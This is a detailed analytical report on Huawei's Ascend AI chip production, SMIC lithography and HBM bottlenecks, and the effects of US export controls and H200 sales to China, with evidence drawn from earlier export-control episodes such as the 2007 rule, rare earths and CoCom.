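Huawei says customers have installed over 1,000 of its older 910C systems, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). At 384 chips each, that would be at least 384,000 chips. The claim is plausible, since Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had made about 610,000 of these chips by the end of 2025.

Software is a bigger weakness. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, with Huawei engineers on hand, but couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's researchers found that the Ascend 910C delivered only 60 percent of the performance of an Nvidia H100, though its specifications are much closer to the H100's. In September 2026 Huawei said that tests of the 950DT, the version it built for training, had gone well, and that many Chinese developers would train on it in 2027.

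At the same event, Huawei moved the release of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027. The chip should roughly match the H200 in arithmetic speed, which analysts writing in late 2025 didn't expect from Huawei before the end of 2027. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's best chip will be 17.5 times as powerful as Huawei's in 2027, but that figure compares Nvidia's Rubin with the Ascend 950. Rubin would be about nine times as powerful as the 960DT. The earlier date helps Huawei only if someone can manufacture the chip in quantity, and Huawei admits that it can't make enough chips for its Chinese customers now.

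### Manufacturing without extreme ultraviolet light

The finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of its light:

half-pitch = k × λ / NA

The smallest half-pitch a lithography machine can print, meaning half the distance between neighbouring lines, is kλ/NA. Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k is a factor that engineers can push down to about 0.3. SMIC's best deep ultraviolet machines have a λ of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, so they print a half-pitch of about 43 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet machines, with a λ of 13.5 nanometres and an NA of 0.33, print a half-pitch of about 12 nanometres.

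SMIC therefore has to expose the same layer several times, a technique called multi-patterning. A machine that exposes a layer four times finishes a quarter as many silicon discs, or wafers, in a day. Each pass must also line up with the last to within a few nanometres, and each adds a chance of ruining the chip. If thirty extra steps each spoiled 1 percent of the chips, the factory would lose about a quarter of them.

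Stray defects do further damage, and large dies suffer most. If defects fall at random, the share of dies that work is:

yield = e^(−A·D)

Here A is the area of a die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone processor with a yield of 70 percent. At the same D, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. The formula also explains Huawei's smaller dies. At the same D, about 18 percent of dies would work at the old size and 35 percent at the new one, so each wafer would provide about twice as much working silicon.

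Published estimates of the real yields are similarly low. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) cites two for Ascend chips, ranging from 5 to 20 percent, and puts Nvidia's yields at a likely 60 to 80 percent. It calculates that the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity to make advanced processors in 2025, and more than 170 times after accounting for the difference in yield.

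SMIC is still improving its manufacturing process. Its newest process in mass production packs about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin, and its next one should fit about 20 percent more. SMIC is also expanding quickly. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) reports a SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's production of Ascend dies would grow 2.75-fold between the first and last quarters of 2026.

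### High-bandwidth memory and the scarcest part

A 910C needs two processor dies and 128 gigabytes of HBM, or eight stacks of the kind Huawei has mostly used. Leaving spoiled packages aside, the number of finished chips is:

chips = the smaller of (dies ÷ 2) and (stacks ÷ 8)

SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could get as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025, enough for 750,000 chips, but expected it to finish only 200,000 to 300,000 because it would run out of memory. On those figures, Huawei needed eight more stacks of memory for each additional chip, and another SMIC factory would not have raised its output.

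The formula was sound, but the estimate of memory supply was too low. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Chinese companies had bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the last months of 2024, before the American controls on memory took effect. If Huawei received 80 percent of them and lost a fifth of its chips in packaging, it had enough memory for about a million 910Cs. The memory controls therefore did little to limit output in their first year.

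Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Its median estimate of this year's production shows how Huawei is getting by.

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half of the chips avoid the shortage because they don't use HBM. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, which matters less for processing a user's prompt than for generating the answer. Huawei keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which handles training and generating answers. The figure for smuggled memory is close to a guess, since Epoch AI inferred it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung products.

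Demand for Huawei's 950DT far exceeds supply. Huawei has raised the chip's price by 60 percent and blames a shortage of components, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia (2026). DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of them in Inner Mongolia, half of Epoch AI's estimate of this year's production.

Chinese HBM comes mainly from CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, with a smaller firm, XMC, well behind. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's HBM wafer starts to grow from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI calculates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make chips equivalent to about a million H100s a year by 2028, roughly 1 percent of what Epoch expects from Nvidia. Adding ten times as much smuggled memory, which would cost over $40 billion, would raise the share only to about 11 percent.

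Memory will matter less by 2028. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte as Huawei's, so its total computing power is nearly 200 times as large. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in 2028 to be 11 times in memory and 9 times in arithmetic per gigabyte, or about 100 times in total. China would then have solved much of its memory problem, but it would be held back by SMIC's processors, which are limited by the lithography machines SMIC lacks.

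### Chinese lithography and the ways around it

Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, and expects SMIC to stay at densities equivalent to a 5-nanometre process until at least the end of the decade. SMIC could reach higher densities with more multi-patterning, but it would make fewer chips at a higher cost. The controls also still allow SMIC to expand with older machines, so IFP wants the United States and its allies to stop all sales of deep ultraviolet immersion tools, the kind SMIC uses to make AI processors.

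Huawei plans to get past SMIC's limits with a method it calls LogicFolding, which stacks two layers of circuits made with SMIC's existing machines and joins them with thousands of tiny copper contacts. Huawei reports that its first folded phone chip, in 2026, fits 54 percent more transistors into the same area and uses 41 percent less power. It aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031.

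An AI chip is much harder to fold than a phone chip. It gives off hundreds of watts of heat, compared with perhaps ten for a phone chip. Its dies are also larger, which makes it less likely that both layers of a stack will work, as they must. In Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, compared with about 1 percent of two-layer AI chips made of 800-square-millimetre dies. Huawei doesn't plan a folded Ascend until 2030. Nvidia will reportedly stack its chips in 2028, on a much denser TSMC process.

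China has an advantage here because its companies have packaged other people's chips for decades and can still import many of the tools. American rules don't cover most of the machines that bond one layer to another. Besi, a leading maker of these machines, got about 27 percent of its sales from Chinese customers in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent in the last quarter. The Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced a competing machine in March 2026. Controls on some other tools, such as those that deposit metal in the connections between layers, may become more of an obstacle when Huawei tries to stack three or more layers.

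### What the output estimates assume

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the most quoted estimates. It puts Huawei's output at about 5 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. These figures deliberately assume generous production of 800,000 chips, then 2 million, then 4 million. In the median case, Huawei makes half as many chips, and the figures are under 3 percent in 2026 and 1 percent in 2027.

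IFP measures output in B300-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's flagship Blackwell chips that could do the same arithmetic, and treats five of Huawei's 910Cs as one B300. It estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 62,000 to 160,000 and American companies' at 6.89 million. The low figure for Huawei comes from SemiAnalysis, which expected output to fall from 146,000 in 2025 because of manufacturing bottlenecks. The high figure comes from Bloomberg, which expected it to rise from 95,000.

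| Estimate | Huawei's output in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| IFP, October 2025 | Equivalent to 310,000 to 800,000 Ascend 910Cs | 1 to 2% of US production |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million chips | under 3% of Nvidia's |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million chips | about 4% of Nvidia's |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million chips | under 4% of Nvidia's, 6% at most |

Early estimates of China's AI chip output were too low. In June 2025 the Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 chips that year, a quarter of what Epoch AI now estimates. McGuire's generous case of 800,000 was double the highest public estimates he knew of, and it seems to have been about right. But the higher number is weaker evidence of what Chinese factories can make than it appears, because many of the parts came from abroad. TSMC had made nearly three million Ascend dies before the United States discovered the orders,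 and every teardown IFP could find in October 2025 showed TSMC processors and Korean memory.

Estimates of Huawei's share agree much more closely than estimates of how many chips it makes. In McGuire's high case, Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, but its share still falls because Nvidia also makes more and much better chips each year.

Forecasts of the Chinese market sound more optimistic. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites Bernstein analysts who think Nvidia's share could fall from 66 percent in 2024 to about 8 percent in the coming years. The research firm TrendForce expected Chinese suppliers to take about half of the high-end market in 2026. Both sets of forecasts can be right, since Huawei can win most of a market that is short of chips and still make a small fraction of what Nvidia does. The $12 billion Huawei expects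 is also a reason for caution about its chips, because it comes to $8,000 each for 1.5 million chips, far below the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT. Either most of the chips are cheaper models or Huawei will sell fewer than Epoch AI thinks.

The crossover date depends on how this output compares with what China would have had without controls. Before the controls began, China provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue. A quarter of Nvidia's 2026 output would be nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, more than six times Huawei's 880,000. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million a year by 2028, a quarter of which is nearly 25 million. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, where Chinese memory production expands 18-fold in four years, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million in 2030. So even if Nvidia's output stopped growing in 2028, Huawei's would still fall short of the lost imports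 in 2030.

This comparison assumes China would have kept its old share. American cloud companies now spend about seven times as much on data centres as Chinese ones, partly because of the controls and partly because they have more money. If China would have bought only a tenth of Nvidia's output, or 10 million chips' worth in 2028, Huawei could pass that level by 2030 in the optimistic scenario, but only if Nvidia's growth stalled.

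The estimates also suggest that no single value of H fits the whole period. If Huawei's foreign memory ran out, its output would hardly grow between 2026 and 2028, because Chinese HBM would mostly replace the lost supply. In the optimistic scenario, output would then nearly quadruple every year until 2030, so controls that look secure in 2028 could look much weaker two years later.

### What the 2022 controls added

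China was trying to build its own chip industry well before the October 2022 rules. Beijing set up a national investment fund for it in 2014, and Washington has been tightening its controls on advanced chips since 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. In 2020 the first Trump administration stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei, so Huawei already needed a Chinese foundry before the 2022 rules. Its best candidate, SMIC, had been without extreme ultraviolet machines, the best available, since 2019.

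The tool limits added in 2022 slow Chinese chipmakers down further, while the ban on Nvidia's best chips sends them customers.

Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, argues that SMIC would be far larger today without the controls. The state of the industry supports him. Chinese chipmakers have eager customers and generous subsidies but are short of working dies and memory, and they need the restricted machines to make more of both. However, part of SMIC's lag comes from the 2019 block and would have happened anyway. Without any controls, SMIC would have had better machines but fewer orders for advanced chips, because Huawei and other Chinese designers would probably have kept ordering from TSMC, as Huawei did until 2020.

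Critics answer that a guaranteed market matters more than machines in the long run. Epoch AI describes how this could work for software. Nvidia's programming tools are good partly because the best AI developers have spent years finding faults in them. If the controls push Chinese developers onto Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei will get the same help, and those developers may share more with it than American ones do with Nvidia. Huawei's engineers would also learn earlier what the next models need.

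This argument is weaker for the first years of the controls. In 2024 Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend 910B chips, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The ban on the best chips left most of the market open to Nvidia's weaker ones. Huawei got a protected market only in 2025, after Washington blocked Nvidia's H20 for three months and Beijing told companies to stop buying it.

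Extra customers also can't raise Huawei's output while it already sells everything it makes. They raise its prices, as the 60 percent increase shows, and the profits and assured future orders help fund factories that open years later. The tool controls hurt Chinese chipmakers first, and the protected market helps them later. The harm is better documented, because analysts can count missing machines and measure low yields. Most evidence of the benefit consists of plans, such as CXMT's memory expansion and the training runs that Huawei expects in 2027, and some of those plans would have existed without the controls.

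### The H200 and the argument for dependence

If closing the Chinese market to American chips helps Huawei, opening it should hurt Huawei. President Trump used this reasoning when he allowed H200 sales in December 2025, saying they would keep American companies ahead by cutting demand for Chinese chips, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long argued that leaving China would benefit its chipmakers.

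Huawei's apparent progress reportedly influenced Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips to China. John Moolenaar, the House committee chairman, objected that this progress came from a chip with illegally obtained Taiwanese and Korean parts (The Straits Times, *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*). IFP argued that since Huawei couldn't meet Chinese demand anyway, American chips would add to China's computing power without replacing any Chinese ones. McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than its own chipmakers could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029.

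After Washington allowed H20 sales in mid-2025, Beijing told companies to stop buying the chip, citing security, which left about 700,000 chips without buyers, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. McGuire thought this was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. IFP also expected such restrictions to be short-lived, because China needed the computing power.

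Chinese companies wanted the H200. Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025) reports that the two companies asked Nvidia about large orders within days. By January, Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million. Beijing was less keen. Officials held emergency meetings and considered making companies buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with every H200, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Nvidia had hoped to ship 40,000 to 80,000 chips by mid-February, but on 24 February a Commerce Department official told Congress that the company had sold none, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

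Meanwhile, Washington was issuing licences under its new case-by-case review. From December 2025 to May 2026, companies applied to ship 3.4 million H200s and AMD MI325Xs to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to figures the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged military backing.

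Few of the approved chips were delivered. About ten companies had clearance to buy H200s by May, but none had received any, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. In July a senior Commerce official said shipments had begun but were very few.

That month, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could apply for limited numbers of H200s to train models but should use Chinese chips first to run the models. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* adds that total approvals might stay below 200,000. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting import approval. The chips in Hong Kong have about two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from all the chips Huawei makes in 2026.

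Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October covered all licensed Hopper products, not just the H200. That total can't include most of the chips in Hong Kong. Eight-chip H200 servers sold in China for roughly $300,000 a year ago, and at that price $2.4 billion would buy about 64,000 chips, which is closer to the number the internet companies reportedly received.

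On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the chips and left them out of its forecasts. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Huang had lost his job the week before, and Washington had announced the remote access rule the previous day, so Beijing's reluctance may not have been the only cause.

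The episode does show that Chinese companies still prefer Nvidia when they can choose. By the end of October an H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan, or $900,000, in mainland China, three times the price a year earlier. But the argument for selling also depends on those purchases taking business from Huawei, and Beijing can prevent that by restricting imports. The rules it set in July would let Nvidia's chips in where Huawei has no good substitute and keep the rest of the market for Chinese suppliers. China would get more computing power while Huawei lost few customers.

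Some of the critics' predictions were wrong too. If Beijing had refused the H20 only to get a better chip, it should have welcomed the H200, which is almost six times as powerful. Eleven months later, it was still holding back most H200s, which hurt its own AI companies. UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China* reports that Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says China had largely refused the chips because it preferred to develop its own industry.

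Huang's side can still argue that the test came too late. By December 2025 Beijing had watched Washington ban, allow, ban and allow again, and any government would hesitate to rely on such a supplier. The offer also came with a 25 percent charge, testing in the United States and approval for only a quarter of the chips companies had asked for. A steady, open market since 2022 might have kept Chinese developers on Nvidia's software and left Huawei with fewer customers to learn from, though no one can test that now.

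Weaker chips may preserve some of China's dependence on Nvidia. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, which need no exception to the export rules and are worth over $35 billion at list price. If Beijing lets them in, Nvidia will keep a large group of Chinese customers without selling another H200.

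## What earlier export controls did to innovation on both sides

We can't observe what would have happened since 2022 if Nvidia had been free to sell its best chips in China, so H, the growth rate of China's supply under the controls, remains partly a guess. Earlier controls offer some evidence because economists can compare Chinese firms that lost access to American goods with similar firms that kept it, and track the American companies that lost the sales.

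### Chinese firms after the 2007 rule

On 19 June 2007 BIS issued the China Military Catch-All Rule, which required exporters to get a licence for certain goods with both civilian and military uses if they knew, or should have known, that the Chinese buyer would put them to military use. Many American firms couldn't tell which customers had links to the army, so they avoided the risk by not selling.

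The rule's first draft covered 77 product categories. After public comments, officials reviewed how useful each product was to a military, how much of it American firms exported and whether China could buy it elsewhere, then dropped 18 categories and kept 59. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures the rule's effects by comparing firms that had imported any of the 59 before 2007 with firms that had imported some of the 18 but none of the 59. American officials had considered both sets of goods sensitive, so the two groups of firms have more in common than importers chosen at random would.

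effect = change at firms that used controlled goods − change at firms that used dropped goods

This method, called difference-in-differences, removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as the 2008 financial crisis. The table gives the effects from 2007 to 2013.

| Outcome | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|
| Imports of controlled goods from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled goods from all countries | −55.4% |
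| R&D spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Number of active inventors | +30.4% |
| Chinese suppliers' patent applications related to controlled goods | +361% |

The affected firms did more research instead of replacing the lost American goods with purchases from elsewhere. Private companies drove the increase.

The 361 percent increase is measured from a very low base. The average supplier filed about 0.02 related patents a year, and the rule added about 0.07, or one extra patent a year for every fourteen suppliers. Their other patents didn't increase significantly. The researchers identified suppliers from tax invoices, available only from 2014, so some of these firms may have started selling to the affected importers after the rule created an opening. That would make the average supplier look more inventive than it was in 2007.

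The evidence that R&D rose is weaker than the evidence that patents rose. When the researchers compared each affected firm with its closest match in size, growth and past research, patents still rose, but the increase in R&D was no longer statistically significant. Simple copying probably doesn't explain the rise in patents, because the Chinese patent office also granted more of them, and it is supposed to reject inventions already known abroad.

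Even so, the affected firms' sales fell by 3.4 percent relative to the comparison group, and their capital fell by 5.7 percent. Liu and colleagues do not determine whether the extra innovation lasted or made the firms more productive.

### How trade carries knowledge

A study of firms can't show what happens to a whole economy's technology. Ma, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, approached that question with a model of 17 economies and the rest of the world. In the model, a country improves its technology by doing research and by buying from others. A factory that buys an American machine, for example, can learn from its design and from the engineers who install it. For any one sector, such as Chinese machinery, the level of technology changes as follows:

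T̂ = Σᵢ δᵢ · η̂ᵢ^ν · R̂ᵢ^ξ

A hat marks the new value divided by the old one, and i indexes every source of the sector's knowledge, at home and abroad. δ is the share of the sector's knowledge that came from a source before the change, η is the share of the sector's purchases that comes from that source, and R is the number of researchers working in the sector. The economists estimated the exponent ν at about 0.3 from patent citations, since a 10 percent rise in trade between two countries goes with a rise of about 3 percent in citations of each other's patents. They set ξ at 0.9, so 10 percent more researchers produce about 9 percent more knowledge.

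Companies in the model hire researchers in proportion to their profits, which grow with sales, so market size determines how much research they do. An export control takes customers from American companies, so they do less research. Chinese companies face less competition at home, so they may do more, but they also learn less from American goods.

Suppose a Chinese sector gets 20 percent of its knowledge from American suppliers and 60 percent from its own research. If a control halves the American share of its purchases, the American contribution falls to 81 percent of what it was (0.5^0.307), and the sector's technology drops by 3.8 percent. Without any gain from other suppliers, the sector would need about 7 percent more researchers to make up the loss.

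Ma and colleagues modeled the American controls as a 30 percent tax on exports to China in six broad sectors with military uses. The table gives the percentage changes.

| Sector | Chinese R&D | Chinese technology | US R&D | US technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | +0.8 | −0.9 | −2.2 | −0.4 |
| Rubber and plastics | 0.0 | −1.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Computers and electronics | −1.2 | −2.2 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
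| Electrical equipment | 0.0 | −1.1 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Machinery | +0.4 | −0.7 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Other transport equipment | +7.2 | +0.8 | −4.2 | −0.8 |

Chinese companies do more research in three of the six sectors, but the increase is large enough to raise the level of technology only in transport equipment. Chinese R&D falls in computers and electronics, the sector that includes chips, probably because Chinese electronics makers use many American parts and lose sales when those parts become more expensive. American R&D falls in all six.

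In the November 2025 version of their paper, Ma, Wang and Zhu find that the controls lower real income by 0.39 percent in China and 0.06 percent in the United States. China would lose 0.42 percent if its companies couldn't change their research at all, so the extra research recovers less than a tenth of the loss. Raising the tax to 100 percent roughly doubles China's loss to 0.82 percent, while the American loss stays about the same at 0.05 percent. The revised version (2026) still finds that the controls sharply reduce the flow of knowledge to China and lower American R&D.

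The best policy in the model depends heavily on its aim. If Washington cared only about American income, it would subsidise exports of computers and electronics to China by 65 percent, because the extra sales would pay for more American research. China would gain even more than the United States. If Washington also wanted to make China poorer, it would block the exports. The subsidy result is hard to take literally, because American R&D in the sector would nearly quintuple, but it shows why raising American income and keeping a lead over China call for opposite policies.

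### More patents without catching up

The two studies are compatible. A company that spends three years reinventing a part it used to import will hire engineers and file patents, but may end up with a part no better than the one it lost. Liu and colleagues count the engineers and patents, while Ma and colleagues estimate the quality of the resulting technology. The affected firms' sales fell after 2007, as one would expect if their research only partly replaced the missing goods.

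The two results are harder to reconcile in size. In the example above, if the whole sector raised its research by 49 percent, its technology would improve by about 26 percent, far more than the 3.8 percent it lost. The results differ partly because Liu and colleagues' figure applies only to firms that had imported the controlled goods, which are a fraction of any sector. But Ma and colleagues' model also assumes that research has to pay for itself through sales, and in China's chip industry the government pays for much of it. If Beijing responds to a control with large subsidies, Chinese research could grow much faster than the model predicts, though shortages of machines and memory would still limit what the money could achieve.

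### Why AI chips are a different case

The 2007 rule withheld particular goods from military users but wasn't meant to stop Chinese companies from making substitutes, and they could still buy the foreign machines and components they needed to do so. According to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, the October 2022 controls were also meant to keep China from developing its own chipmaking tools, by denying it Western components. A Chinese supplier trying to replace a controlled part in 2008 had access to far more foreign machines and components than SMIC does now.

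The supply of advanced AI chips is also much more concentrated than the supply of goods controlled in 2007. The 59 categories in the 2007 rule were mostly ordinary industrial goods, such as machinery and electrical equipment, and the United States acted alone. Only a handful of companies make advanced AI chips and the tools used to make them, and several of those companies' home governments have joined the controls. All this suggests a slower Chinese recovery than after 2007, and therefore a lower H.

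Other differences suggest the opposite. Chinese companies are far larger and more capable than they were in 2007, and the reward for replacing Nvidia is much greater than for replacing a machine part. Some of the response also began before the controls, as CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out for chipmaking tools.

*Technological rivalry and optimal dynamic policy in an open economy* (Bai, Jin and Lu, 2025) shows in theory that a government can influence research in another country by committing to future trade policies, because companies decide what to develop based on the policies they expect. If Chinese chipmakers expect tighter controls, they have a reason to invest before the controls arrive. By the same logic, a promise to keep selling would discourage that investment only if they believed it.

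Ma and colleagues' results are also difficult to apply to AI chips. Their model uses data from 2015 to 2019, puts AI chips in the same sector as cameras and phones, and treats imports mainly as a source of knowledge. But AI chips are valuable for the calculations they do, and a developer who can't get enough of them has to run fewer experiments, however much its engineers know. The loss of 0.39 percent of income is therefore almost no help in estimating how far the controls delay China's AI.

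### What controls cost the companies that export

Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, matched 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes that BIS had put on its restricted lists with records of who supplies whom. They then tracked the share prices of 156 American suppliers around the day a customer was listed. The shares fell by 2.5 percent more than general market movements would explain, an average loss of $857 million in market value per supplier and about $130 billion in total.

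The suppliers' revenue, profits and employment also fell relative to similar firms, and banks lent to them less readily. The suppliers did not cut capital spending significantly. Much of the damage came from their own caution. After one customer was added to a list, suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that weren't on any list, at a rate 50 to 75 percent higher than that of comparable exporters, probably because they feared these customers would pass the goods on. Over the next three years they found no replacement customers at home or in friendly countries. The listed Chinese companies, meanwhile, turned to Chinese suppliers and bought more from foreign firms that the rules didn't cover.

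Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) gives a higher total of $158 billion in lost market value, along with falls of 8.9 percent in the affected companies' revenue and 7.3 percent in their jobs, and attributes these figures to Federal Reserve economists. It compares the $158 billion with an $18 billion loss for the Chinese targets and concludes that the controls hurt American companies more. The comparison is weak because only companies with traded shares can lose market value, and many of the targets are universities and institutes. It also leaves out the purpose of the controls, which can slow the Chinese army even if a supplier's shareholders lose money.

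Chip companies have done better than these averages suggest. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* covers the 30 companies in a leading chip stock index and sorts them by whether their managers told investors that the controls affected them. Affected companies spent 68 percent more on R&D in the two years after the October 2022 rules than in the two years before, while unaffected companies spent 27 percent more. After the US added Huawei to the Entity List in 2019, both groups had raised R&D by about 30 percent.

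CSIS recognises that the 2022 figures don't show controls help innovation. Washington restricted the chips that go into AI data centres, so the affected companies were also the ones that gained most from the AI boom. Nobody knows how much more they would have spent on R&D with full access to China. Ma and colleagues' model predicts a fall of about 1 percent in American electronics R&D, which would be too small to detect against a 68 percent rise. The CSIS study is therefore better evidence against a large loss than against a small one.

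Toolmakers' sales have been a misleading guide to the controls' effects, because the threat of controls brought orders forward. China's purchases from three leading toolmakers grew faster than the rest of the world's in every year from 2016 to 2024, according to a CSIS report described in Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher* (2024). Chinese factories were probably stocking up, and some struggled to use all the machines they bought. Some of the strong performance that defenders of the controls cite may therefore reflect orders that would otherwise have come later. American toolmakers could lose sales for longer if Chinese factories redesign their production lines to avoid American tools. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* warns that this is already happening, and that the money goes to Chinese, European and Asian toolmakers, which can spend it on research.

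Defenders accept that controls make American companies lose sales. CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?*, a reply to one of Crosignani's co-authors, argues that a company's position relative to its competitors matters more. A lost sale to Huawei does limited harm if nobody else makes it, but more if a foreign competitor does, because China still gets the technology and the competitor earns the profit. ASML benefited in this way until the Dutch government restricted its exports. Both sides of the debate therefore have reason to want allies to act together. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, think Washington currently has the worst combination, because important technology still reaches China while American companies have less incentive to invest.

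### China's own experience with rare earths

China has also restricted exports. In 2010, after a diplomatic dispute with Japan, it cut its export quotas for rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and catalysts. China produced over 90 percent of the world's supply, and some prices rose by as much as 4,500 percent, according to NDTV's *Harvard Study Says China's Rare Earth Restrictions Drive Innovation Abroad*.

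*Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) found that China's rare earth restrictions set off a surge of innovation around the world. Industries that depended more on rare earths filed more patents related to them and increased their exports relative to other industries. In the economists' model, better technology offset the losses from the restrictions. According to the Cato Institute's *Global Industry Will Outmaneuver China's Rare Earth Export Controls*, refineries changed catalysts, magnet makers used less of the metals, and many buyers evaded the quotas. New mines in the United States and Australia helped bring China's share down to about 70 percent by 2014. The Cato Institute campaigns for free trade, but its account fits the academic evidence.

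China's earlier limits on rare earth exports are the clearest example of an export restriction that backfired, but they still left the rest of the world dependent on China. When prices fell after 2011, new producers outside China struggled to compete, and their governments didn't keep them going. NDTV puts China's share above 90 percent again, though this figure and the earlier one may count different stages of production. In April 2025, Beijing restricted rare earth exports again. Beijing seems unlikely to make those governments' mistake with its own chipmakers, judging by how it held back Nvidia's H200.

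### Soviet computers and Indian rockets

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies limited sales of strategic goods to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Its rules covered transistors by the mid-1950s. In the late 1960s, Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers instead of relying on their own designs. The first copies appeared in the early 1970s, after IBM had launched the next generation, and Soviet computing stayed years behind until the country collapsed.

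CoCom was probably only part of the reason the Soviet Union lagged in chips. Soviet factories had trouble making reliable chips in large numbers, and they had no competitive consumer market to pay for improvements. China has such a market, and private companies led the response to the 2007 rule. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for controls on China, suggests in its title that such controls are more difficult today.

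CoCom's controls also leaked. In the 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg, both from member countries, supplied the Soviet Union with equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. American machine-tool makers were already losing customers to Japanese competitors when Washington responded by tightening its own rules. CEPA's *H200* argues that Washington did this so clumsily that it drove those companies out of business, but the competition was also a cause. American satellite makers were also hurt after Congress placed commercial satellites under arms export rules in 1999. European companies began to sell satellites without American parts, and Congress eventually relaxed the rules.

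India's rocket programme shows how long a narrow control can work. In 1991 a Soviet agency agreed to sell India cryogenic engines, which burn extremely cold liquid fuels, and the technology to make them. The United States objected that the deal broke an agreement among supplier countries to limit the spread of missile technology, and it imposed sanctions. Russia then sold India engines but kept the technology. India's own engine first flew successfully in 2014, so the denial lasted about twenty years. The technology was difficult and few countries had it. But once India had mastered it, the United States could no longer threaten to withhold it.

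*A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (Goswami) sorts cases like these by how concentrated the supply is and how well the suppliers' governments cooperate.

| | Governments cooperate | Governments don't cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Nuclear technology: most effective | Supercomputers: moderately effective |
| Many suppliers | Biotechnology: limited effect | Encryption in the 1990s: least effective |

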